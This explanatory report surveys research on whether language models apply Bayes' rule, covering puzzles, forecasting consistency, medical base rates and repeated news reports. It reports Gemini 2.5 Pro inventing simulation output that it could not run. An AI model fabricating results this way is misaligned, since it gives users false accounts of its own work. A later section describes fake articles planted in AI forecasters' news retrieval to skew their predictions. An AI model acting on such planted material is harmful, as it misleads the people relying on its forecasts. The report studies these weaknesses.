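In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models on puzzles that no textbook contains. Each puzzle has eight invented proteins and six possible experiments. The model receives the prior probability of each protein, the exact statistics of what each experiment would show, and the results so far. It must then state the posterior probability of every protein.

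Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B answered without step-by-step reasoning, and none of them followed Bayes' rule accurately. In a smaller example, four proteins were equally likely before a single measurement. The correct probabilities after the measurement were 96.7 percent for a protein called Xylocorein and 3.3 percent for one called Nebulase, but Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3 and 35.7 percent. It ranked Xylocorein first and correctly ruled out the other two proteins, but it treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29 as though the ratio were 1.8.

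Errors like this also led the models to choose worse experiments. By the end of the full puzzles, each of the five models gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a perfect Bayesian reasoner did.

The last three of those models can also reason step by step before answering, and when they did, their answers were very close to the exact posteriors, however many experiments they had seen. In the example above, Gemma 4 31B gave exactly 96.7 and 3.3 percent. The remaining errors were arithmetic slips and cases where a model ran out of space before finishing. The models also wasted effort rechecking correct answers, often for thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

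The researchers also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals. The game has no official likelihood ratios, so they tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely each animal was to produce each answer, combined those probabilities with Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the model's overall estimate. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

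Reasoning alone failed on the protein puzzles that have no exact formula. The table shows three ways Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one of these puzzles after two experiments.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
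| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

With reasoning only, Gemini correctly identified that the problem called for a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the output. Gemma 4 31B didn't make up output. When told not to simulate, Gemini used rough approximations and gave zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42 percent chance. Zero is an especially bad estimate because multiplying it by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so later evidence can't raise it. Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation, and every answer was within 1.5 percentage points of the truth.

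So an advisor that has the numbers can now usually combine them correctly if it reasons or runs code before it answers. A chatbot that replies at once may still get even a simple case badly wrong. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude used base rates quite accurately but judged someone else who did the same to be incompetent and immoral, a result that bears on stereotypes.

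### Recalling a base rate and judging the evidence

Li and Rui's hardest test supplied no numbers. Five models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large) read a description of a graduate student named Adam and estimated the probability that he was studying agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. Agricultural and veterinary science has by far the fewest students, but the description made Adam sound like one of them. All five models gave probabilities that closely followed how much Adam resembled a student in each field, and the fields with the most students tended to get the lowest probabilities.

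Strong enough evidence could justify that, so Li and Rui also asked the models how likely the description would be for a student in each field and for a student outside it. The models' estimates implied a likelihood ratio near 1, so by those estimates the description was almost no evidence of a student's field.

When told to use Bayes' rule, GPT-4o had trouble recalling the base rate. Asked directly, it estimated that 2 to 4 percent of students were in agricultural and veterinary science, but in the middle of a Bayesian calculation it used figures between 10 and 30 percent. If the evidence is three times as common among students in that field as among other students, correct arithmetic gives a posterior of 8.5 percent from a base rate of 3 percent, and 43 percent from a base rate of 20 percent.

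Current models can supply more facts than these could, and many can search for a published figure, so recall is probably a smaller problem now for common questions. A search is less likely to help in judging the strength of the evidence. Graduate enrollment figures are public, but few people have counted how many agriculture students fit Adam's description.

### Answers from separate conversations

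A model that has no stable estimate may give a different probability each time someone asks. Filbry and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B forecasting questions about politics, business and technology. They checked the answers against three consistency rules, using ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent, a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one it includes, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

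When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, almost every combination of model and contradiction had a failure rate above 50 percent. Gemini gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 percent chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent of the Donbas by a certain date, but an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent by then.

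Anyone who bet according to such probabilities could lose money whatever happened. At Gemini's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if China blockades Taiwan costs 35 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 88 cents. Exactly one of them pays out, so someone who buys both for $1.23 loses 23 cents either way. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

When the researchers asked the questions in one conversation, contradictions fell to 10 percent of the scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The models can evidently apply the rules to an earlier answer they can see, but that answer may still be wrong. If a model first gives 35 percent when the true figure is 12, it can be consistent by giving 65 percent next.

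The failure rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the test counted any discrepancy, however small. The models' answers also include some randomness, and the models had to reply with a single number. Still, a gap like that between 60 and 80 percent could change a decision. A user could ask whether the restaurant will succeed in one conversation and whether it will fail in another, then average the two implied chances of success. For the Taiwan question, averaging 35 percent with the 12 percent implied by the opposite question gives 23.5 percent. As with averaging over reference classes, this tends to reduce error but can't remove a mistake that both answers share.

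*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's chances of winning several states shortly before the 2020 election. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one, but people broke this rule in 58.5 percent of the relevant judgments and GPT-5 in 18.8 percent. The two candidates' chances of winning the same state should add up to 100 percent. People's totals were off by an average of 25 points, while GPT-5's were almost always exact.

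GPT-5 looks far more consistent here than the models in the Taiwan example, but it could see its seven most recent answers. The study asked for the six single-state probabilities first, so all of them fell within those seven. This makes the test more like a single conversation than a series of separate ones. GPT-5 had probably also learned who won in 2020. And the study didn't test base rates, since a model that answered 50 percent for each candidate in every state would pass the addition test perfectly.

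### How neglect and under-updating can both occur

Base-rate neglect makes an estimate depend too much on the case, and under-updating makes it depend too little, so they seem to be opposites. But an advisor can give too little weight to both the base rate and the evidence. Suppose that it gives the base rate a weight a and the evidence a weight b:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

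In Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. Base-rate neglect means that a, the weight on the base rate, is below 1, and under-updating means that b, the weight on the evidence, is below 1. The table shows the results of different weights for the cab problem and for the restaurant with advance sales. The restaurant example has a base rate of 10 percent and a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Weight on base rate (a) | Weight on evidence (b) | Cab is Blue | Restaurant succeeds |
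|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 46% | 37% |

An advisor that gives the base rate and the evidence half the weight each deserves comes close to the right answer about the cab, because its two errors nearly cancel. The same weights make its estimate for the restaurant 12 points too high, so one good answer doesn't show that an advisor weighs both correctly. A test can measure the weight an advisor gives the base rate by changing the base rate while keeping the evidence the same, as Kahneman and Tversky did, and the weight it gives the evidence by doing the reverse.

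People's average weight on the base rate was about 0.4 in the lawyers and engineers problem, while GPT-4o's was about 0.1 in the computer scientist problem. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured the weight on the evidence instead. They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained only to predict text and without the further training that makes a chatbot.

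The researchers did not ask the models for probabilities but measured how likely each model was to continue a text in a certain way. For example, they measured how likely it was to name Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as the speaker's favorite author, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for social observers. They also measured how likely that remark was to follow each author's name, which gives the model's own likelihood ratio. Every model they tested changed its probabilities less than its own likelihood ratios required. For the largest and smallest models in each family, the weight on the evidence was between about 0.30 and 0.48. At 0.48, news of the advance sales would raise the restaurant's chances from 10 percent to only 16. Larger models usually came closer to Bayes' rule.

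Imran and colleagues don't know why the models under-update. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios may explain part of the gap, because it would make the models seem to update less than they do. They also warn against applying the result to larger models or to models with further training. But Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, under-updated when it answered the protein example without reasoning, and the correct likelihood ratio in that example was known exactly.

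According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B changed its estimates by about the right amount early in a series of repeated games but by too little later.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated scientific research, found neglect instead. An LLM with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis read 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. Such balanced evidence gives little reason to abandon the belief, but the model's estimate dropped to 51 percent. Explicitly combining the prior with the evidence gave 74 percent. The model seems to have relied on the text in front of it and disregarded its prior.

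The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may explain some of the difference. *AutoDiscovery* suggests that this training makes models rely too heavily on the information in the prompt. Li and Rui propose a more specific cause, the part of the training that compares one preferred answer with one rejected answer, because it teaches the model what distinguishes good answers from bad ones but not how common each kind is. These are conjectures, and testing them would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

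Both errors can also appear within one conversation. Suppose an advisor starts with a 10 percent chance of success, hears about the advance sales, neglects the base rate and says 75 percent. It then learns something three times as common among restaurants that fail, which cancels the good news and should bring the estimate back to 10 percent. If it under-updates by giving this evidence only half weight, its estimate will fall only to 63 percent, and both errors will have left the founder too optimistic.

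### When nobody supplies the numbers

Language models do best on problems that include all the information needed to solve them. The protein puzzles specify the prior and exactly how every experiment behaves, and the cab problem says how accurate the witness was when tested. Users such as founders and patients seldom know the base rate, let alone the likelihood ratio, and may tell the advisor the same fact twice.

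Correct arithmetic doesn't fix wrong inputs, and errors in the inputs compound. Suppose the advisor takes the base rate of success for restaurants to be 20 percent when it is really 10, and the likelihood ratio for advance sales to be 6 when it is really 3. The first error could come from a trade magazine that rarely writes about failures, and the second from an enthusiastic founder. Even if the advisor reasons carefully and checks its work in code, it will give the restaurant a 60 percent chance of success, when the right answer is 25 percent.

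## Do AI systems take account of how common a disease is?

Medicine is a good field for checking whether an advisor starts from the right base rate, because researchers have measured how common many diseases are and how often many tests are wrong. Language models change their diagnoses when someone tells them what kind of patient to expect. When they have to recall the base rate themselves, their estimates have sometimes been more accurate than clinicians' estimates. They do worst on very rare diseases, though even an advisor that used base rates perfectly would miss some of those.

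### Reading a test result

The pretest probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before a test result comes in. It depends on how common the disease is and on what the doctor already knows about the patient, such as age and symptoms. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. These two figures give the likelihood ratios that Bayes' rule needs:

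positive result: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

negative result: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, asked surgeons about a patient who had hurt a wrist in a fall. Before any scan, the chance of a fracture in the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, was about 5 percent. A CT scan with 85 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity showed a possible fracture. Of 100 such patients, 5 have the fracture and about 4 of them test positive, but so do about 24 of the 95 who don't have it. About 15 percent of positive scans therefore show a real fracture. A positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 3.4 (0.85/0.25), so with starting odds of 1 to 19, a fracture is still unlikely. A negative scan would have lowered the chance to about 1 percent.

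Only 16 of the 142 surgeons chose the answer that put the chance of a fracture at about 15 percent. Another 76 said that the scan made a fracture more likely but not certain, which is true but doesn't show what probability they had in mind. The other 50 relied mainly or entirely on the scan.

A high pretest probability matters just as much. In another scenario, the surgeon was 99 percent sure that a bone had died, and a test with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity came back negative. The chance that the bone was dead was still 84 percent, but only 28 percent of surgeons called it high.

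### Where clinicians go wrong

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, to estimate the chance of disease before and after common tests. The practitioners overestimated this chance by 2 to 10 times compared with published evidence, mostly because their pretest estimates were too high.

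The mammogram question shows this best because the patient, a 45-year-old woman, had no symptoms or particular risk factors, so there was little to consider except the base rate. Her chance of having breast cancer before the test was 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but the practitioners' median estimate was 5 percent. After a positive mammogram, their median estimate rose to 50 percent. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of 19, which is within the range of 13 to 33 that the evidence supports. If they had started from 0.25 percent and applied the same ratio, they would have reached 4.5 percent, which is about right.

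Pretest probabilities don't fully explain the practitioners' errors. For a woman with chest pain, their median estimate of the chance of heart disease rose from 10 percent to 70 percent after a positive exercise stress test. That implies a likelihood ratio of 21, but the actual ratio is between 2 and 3. Most practitioners also neglected the base rate when the survey supplied it. If 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and a test has 100 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, a person who tests positive has a 2 percent chance of having the disease, but the median answer was 95 percent.

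### Language models on the same cases

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 each of the survey's five cases 100 times. The table shows median estimates for four of the cases.

| Case | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before an X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
| After a positive X-ray | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
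| After a negative X-ray | 10–19% | 50% | 25% |
| Breast cancer, before a mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| After a positive mammogram | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| After a negative mammogram | Under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Heart disease, before a stress test | 1–4% | 10% | 3% |
| After a positive stress test | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary infection, before a culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% |
| After a positive culture | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

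GPT-4's initial estimate of the probability of breast cancer was about four times too high, while the clinicians' was about 20 times too high. GPT-4's estimate for heart disease before the stress test was correct, and it gave the correct answer of 2 percent in the fifth case, which supplied the base rate.

GPT-4 was less good at judging the tests. It raised its estimate of the probability of disease from 3 to 69 percent after a stress test, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, roughly 30 times the real one. Its estimate of 8 percent after a positive mammogram was partly luck, because it started too high and then updated too little. The patient with the supposed urinary infection had bacteria in his urine but no infection. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the suggestion in the question that he might have one.

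GPT-4 is now an old model. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the same cases to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its estimates were much like GPT-4's, except that they were closer to the evidence on the stress test.

The researchers also compared o1 with two experienced doctors on 79 cases from a Boston emergency room, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported when *Science* published the study. With only the information available on arrival, o1 found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 percent for the doctors. The researchers picked the patients at random, so a model that kept proposing rare illnesses instead of common ones would have done badly. But the graders scored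 lists of possible diagnoses, and a list can include a rare disease next to a common one without lowering the score. The result therefore doesn't show what probability o1 would have given each.

Smaller models did much worse on hospital records. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients. The models' stated probabilities were hardly better than chance at separating patients who had a condition from those who didn't. Heart failure affected 11 percent of the patients, and Llama's stated probabilities for it were off by an average of 77 percentage points. Adding the patient's sex to the description cut this error to 1 point. If one ordinary detail can change its estimates that much, Llama has no stable base rate for heart failure. A conventional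 classifier trained on the same hospital's records was better at both discrimination and calibration.

### Telling a model what to expect

*Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from a radiology journal's monthly quiz, asking for three possible diagnoses for each. The three included the correct diagnosis 64.9 percent of the time. This rose to 70.2 percent when Claude was told that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases and unusual presentations are more likely, and fell to 59.9 percent when it was told that it was a primary care doctor seeing a patient in a clinic.

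One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. Claude named it only when told the case came from a quiz. Otherwise it suggested pelvic inflammatory disease, diverticulitis and colorectal cancer, which are all more common. Those suggestions would have been sensible in a real clinic, so the lower score under the primary care prompt is due more to the false prompt than to bad reasoning. Claude adjusted its suggestions in the right direction each time, but the prompts contained no rates, so the test can't show whether it adjusted them enough.

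A doctor's suspicion is another kind of pretest information, although it concerns the patient more than how common the disease is. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, GPT-5 diagnosed 93 of 100 patients correctly from blood count reports that included the doctor's initial suspicion, and 79 without it. Grok 4 agreed with the suspicion in 96 cases but with the final diagnosis in 89, so it must have repeated at least seven wrong suspicions.

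### Leaving the calculation to another program

A developer can also store the base rates in a table, separate from the language model. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the language model only talks to the patient and turns the answers into structured observations. A separate program holds the prevalence of each disease and the probability of each symptom given each disease. It updates the probability of each disease by Bayes' rule, chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, and gives a diagnosis once one disease's probability passes a set threshold. If none does, it gives no diagnosis.

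The researchers tested the program on simulated patients, 50 for each comparison. On one set, the program paired with the small model GPT-5.4-nano correctly diagnosed 78 percent of patients, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each correctly diagnosed 60 percent on their own. But the program's table came from records in the same synthetic data set as the patients, so its base rates were bound to fit them. The researchers therefore ran another test using tables of figures they got from a leading language model. In that test, the program with a cheap model matched the leading model's accuracy on the cases where the program gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the cost per token. The well-matched base rates therefore probably explain part of the program's 18-point lead in the earlier test.

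The program can also diagnose only the diseases in its table. It assumes that symptoms occur independently among patients with the same disease, so it can partly double-count related ones such as fever and chills.

*ProbMedTOD* (2026) fills in the table by having a language model estimate how many adults per million currently have each disease, with an instruction not to answer zero just because a disease is rare. A separate prompt asks how often each symptom occurs in people with the disease. Storing the prevalence estimates keeps the base rate from changing in the middle of a calculation, as it did with GPT-4o in the previous section.

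### Diseases that almost nobody has

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested models on 2,000 records of patients with confirmed diagnoses, sorted by how common each disease is. The models received a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and ranked five possible diseases. The table shows how often the first answer was correct.

| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Ultra-rare diseases |
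|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Program that matches findings to disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The matching program's lead over DeepSeek is within the margin of error. Its score on ultra-rare diseases could be as low as 5.2 percent under a stricter check for overlap between the patient records and the disease profiles. The small models were also badly overconfident about ultra-rare diseases, so a doctor could not have relied on their stated confidence as a warning.

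Other studies have had similar results. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) found that traditional software for rare diseases still outperformed language models. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) found that models did far worse on rare diseases in real clinical notes than earlier studies had reported. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, four models did well on a common disease but were weaker and less consistent on a rare one, although comparing only two diseases can't show whether the gap came from rarity or difficulty.

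A model can use base rates correctly and still score low on rare diseases. Suppose one disease affects 1,000 people in a million and another affects one. If 1 percent of the people with the common disease have a certain set of findings, and so does the person with the rare disease, then 10 of the 11 people with those findings have the common disease. An advisor that follows Bayes' rule will rank the common disease first for all 11 and be wrong about the person with the rare one. It should still mention the rare disease, with a probability of about 9 percent.

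Nearly half the patients in Jiang and colleagues' sample had ultra-rare diseases, so a model using ordinary prevalence would have had the wrong base rates for that test. The matching program uses only how well the findings fit each disease, which is an advantage when rare diseases are so heavily represented but would be a drawback in an ordinary clinic.

### Quiz cases and ordinary patients

Language models learn from text, and how often people write about a disease is a poor guide to how many people have it. Journals and quizzes favor unusual cases, so a model might suggest rare diseases too readily. But a model might also fail to recognize a rare disease, because each one may appear in only a few documents, while common ones appear in millions.

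Text frequency carries some medical information. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) answered multiple-choice diagnosis questions from medical licensing exams by counting how often each diagnosis appeared in a model's training text and how often it appeared near the patient's symptoms. Counting got 46.7 percent right, and OLMo 7B, a model trained on that text, got 44.1 percent. But the two methods mostly got different questions right, so the model was not simply doing the same count.

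Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared 360 published radiology teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Rare diseases made up 45.6 percent of the teaching cases but only 8.6 percent of the routine cases, so the prior odds of a rare disease were about 9 times lower in the routine cases. Findings that justify a 70 percent chance of a rare disease in a teaching case would justify only about 21 percent in a routine case.

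Given only the patient's history, nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases. In the routine cases, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases. The models may have seen some of the teaching cases during training, which would explain part of the reversal. When the models were also given images, five did better on rare diseases in the routine cases, but there were only 31 such patients.

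The evidence that models miss rare diseases is much stronger than the evidence that they suggest them too often. Scores on rare cases can't show whether a model suggests rare diseases too often, because a model that suggested one to every patient would score well. Researchers would have to count how many patients with common illnesses receive a rare diagnosis, and none of these studies reports that figure. Claude's answers about the quiz cases suggest that, without any context, it favored common diseases too much for a quiz.

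It is also unclear whether models miss rare diseases because less text mentions them. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text, models still did worse on the rarer ones, but the study had too few matched pairs to rule out this explanation.

There is direct evidence of a different kind of overestimate, in which a model overstates the probability of whatever disease the question names. GPT-4 did this with pneumonia and urinary infection, and Llama did it with heart failure, none of which is rare. A patient who asks a chatbot whether a headache could be a brain tumor also names a disease, though asking is little evidence of a tumor.

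## How much should a vivid or repeated account of the case count?

An account's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio. For a founder's description of a planned restaurant, that is how many times more likely an advisor would be to hear it if the restaurant will succeed than if it will fail. Length and vividness don't matter in themselves, so an hour-long description may be weak evidence. Founders whose restaurants later closed could have talked for an hour too. Extra detail can even make a story less likely to be true, because each added detail could be wrong.

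An advisor usually hears about a fact instead of observing it, and the report is often weaker evidence than the fact would be. The source may be wrong, the teller may have chosen what to mention, or several reports may come from one origin. Many language models treat repeated reports as extra confirmation. The best current models can avoid this mistake almost perfectly, but only when someone tells them exactly how the reports are related.

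### When the source may be wrong

In the restaurant example, 60 percent of successes and 20 percent of failures had advance sales, so the fact triples the odds of success and raises the chance from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose every founder with advance sales claims to have them, and so do 10 percent of founders without any. An advisor then hears the claim from 64 percent of the successes and 28 percent of the failures. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2.3, and the chance of success falls to 20 percent. If 30 percent of founders without advance sales make the claim, the chance falls to 15 percent.

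False reports weaken the strongest evidence most. Suppose half of the successful restaurants and none of the failures had a contract that guaranteed enough customers. A real contract would make success certain. But if 5 percent of founders without such a contract claim to have one, the advisor hears the claim from 52.5 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. The claim is then 10.5 times as common among successes, which raises the chance of success to only 54 percent. Seeing the contract would settle the question, but a longer description of it would help only if the description were hard to invent.

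### When the teller chose what to mention

Suppose ten facts, such as the lease and the location, bear on a restaurant's chances of success. Each is favorable for 60 percent of restaurants that succeed and 40 percent of those that fail, independently of the others. The founder mentions three favorable facts. How much these should change the advisor's estimate depends on how the founder came to mention them.

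| How the three favorable facts came up | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor chose three facts to ask about, and all were favorable | 3.4 | 27% |
| The founder looked for three favorable facts and stopped there | 1.2 | 12% |
| The founder mentioned every favorable fact there was | 0.2 | 2% |

Each favorable fact has a ratio of 1.5, so three of them multiply to 3.4, which is the right figure if the advisor chose the facts. But a founder who wants to mention three good things can nearly always find them, because 99 percent of successes and 83 percent of failures have at least three. An advisor therefore has to ask what this founder would have said if the restaurant were going to fail. If the founder would have said much the same, the account is weak evidence, even if all of it is true. If the founder has already mentioned everything favorable, the other seven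 facts must be unfavorable.

An advisor can't tell from the account alone which row applies, but it can move the conversation toward the first row by choosing what to ask. A founder who wouldn't have mentioned a bad lease may still describe it honestly when asked.

### When reports share an origin

Suppose the odds of success are 1:9 and the advisor hears three reports, each of which would triple those odds by itself. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 27:9, a 75 percent chance. If they are three copies of one report, the odds rise only to 3:9, a 25 percent chance.

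In many real cases, reports are only partly independent. Suppose three friends praise the food after the same trial dinner. If the kitchen had an unusually good night, all three may overrate the restaurant, but each friend also has their own taste, so the second and third opinions add some evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a simple model in which a shared source may be wrong and each report may be wrong about the source. The table applies this model to three favorable reports that are each right 75 percent of the time, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 3.

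| Correlation between the reports' errors | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 27 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 1 (copies) | 3 | 25% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes most of what the extra reports would otherwise add.

Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran duplicate-detection software on 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. It matched 18.9 percent to a near-copy from another outlet, usually because both outlets had used the same agency story or had the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the articles were only about 28 percent of a larger collection, so many of their copies were left out of the sample. The software also detects only similar wording. When the researchers had language models reword 200 articles, it matched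 none of the new versions to the originals.

### How language models react to repetition

Metales and colleagues also showed four language models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 claims that each model accepted. The last column gives the results when a note explained that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with the note |
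|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Accepting a false claim was not necessarily unreasonable, because the models had no way to check the claims and accepted true claims about invented people just as often. But the two small models were wrong to become much more confident because of copies. Llama seems to have reacted to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64 to 76 percent could be chance. However, the model overreacted to the note, because three reprints provide as much evidence as one report, and it had accepted 64 percent of the claims after seeing just one.

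Repeated news can also change a forecast. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested AI forecasters on 500 forecasting questions from ForecastBench whose outcomes were already known. The answer was yes for 15 percent of them. The forecasters searched 17.4 million news articles, kept the relevant ones that predated the forecast, summarized them, and took the median of five probability estimates. The researchers then added fake articles that a small language model had written to support a particular answer.

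One fake article supporting "yes" raised the forecast by an average of 13 percentage points, five by about 21, and ten by 27. Five balanced articles on the same topic raised it by only about 4 points, so most of the effect came from the claims in the fake articles. Labeling the publisher as a major news agency or as an obscure website made almost no difference.

One forecasting question was whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025. Five fake articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings raised the forecast from 15 to 95 percent, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 108. Five independent articles would justify that change if each had a ratio of about 2.5, but these all came from the same author.

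The forecaster believed a false report and also counted it five times, and the study doesn't fully separate the effects of these two mistakes. Anyone who trusted the first article about missing reserves should have raised the forecast a good deal, so part of the damage came from believing it. On average, one article had about half the effect of ten. Some of the additional effect of ten articles probably came from the search step, which was more likely to find at least one fake when there were more of them.

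One version of the forecaster was told to stress base rates and discount speculative coverage. Without fake articles, it was more accurate than the standard version, with a Brier score of 0.184 compared with 0.250. But five fakes supporting "yes" raised its forecasts by 29 points, more than the standard version's 21, and worsened its score to 0.432. This version also kept fewer articles and judged their relevance more strictly. The fakes were written to suit the question, so they passed this filter more easily than real news did. On average, they made up 3.7 of the 5 articles it could keep, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the standard version. Because of these other differences, we can't tell what the instruction about base rates did by itself, but it wasn't enough to protect the forecast from the fakes.

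Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median helped more. A single fake article then raised the forecast by only 3 points, but five still raised it by 13 because they often outnumbered the real ones. All these forecasters used 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

Even the way a program divides text into records can change how much weight a language model gives it. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports 104,402 trials on six open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. One test presented 160 words from a single source either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, though the words and their order stayed the same. Merging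 four separate sources into one record lowered the probability of the answer they supported by 9 to 32 points. Presenting four copies of one source shifted the probability by 9 to 52 points.

Part of this effect comes from formatting, since four records have extra headings and labels. When Liu and colleagues kept the headings and labels equal, the effect shrank to between 1 and 13 points. In another test, four texts in different styles repeated the claims of one advertising campaign for an invented product. Splitting them into separate records helped the product in three models but hurt it in Mistral 7B, so no single correction would work for every model. A developer can remove exact copies before they reach the model, but has to decide which differently worded texts come from the same source.

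### Recognizing a shared origin and allowing for it

A model may correctly identify that two reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical papers. One trial of the migraine drug erenumab had produced a main report and a later analysis, and a separate trial had produced another report. GPT-5.5 correctly picked out the paper from an independent study all ten times it was asked, but when asked in separate conversations to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent support all five times. The same happened for an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In two later cases, an instruction to group papers by trial cut this error from four times in five to none. These are only five cases, but the mistake is easy to make with medical literature because a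 single trial often leads to several papers.

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, found a similar gap with sources' track records. Two sources disagreed about which of two answers was correct. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in only four. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time provides no information, so an advisor should side with the better one. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol each identified the source with the better record at least 98 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the two records, GPT-6 Sol's choice always switched with them. The swap changed Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by only 6.

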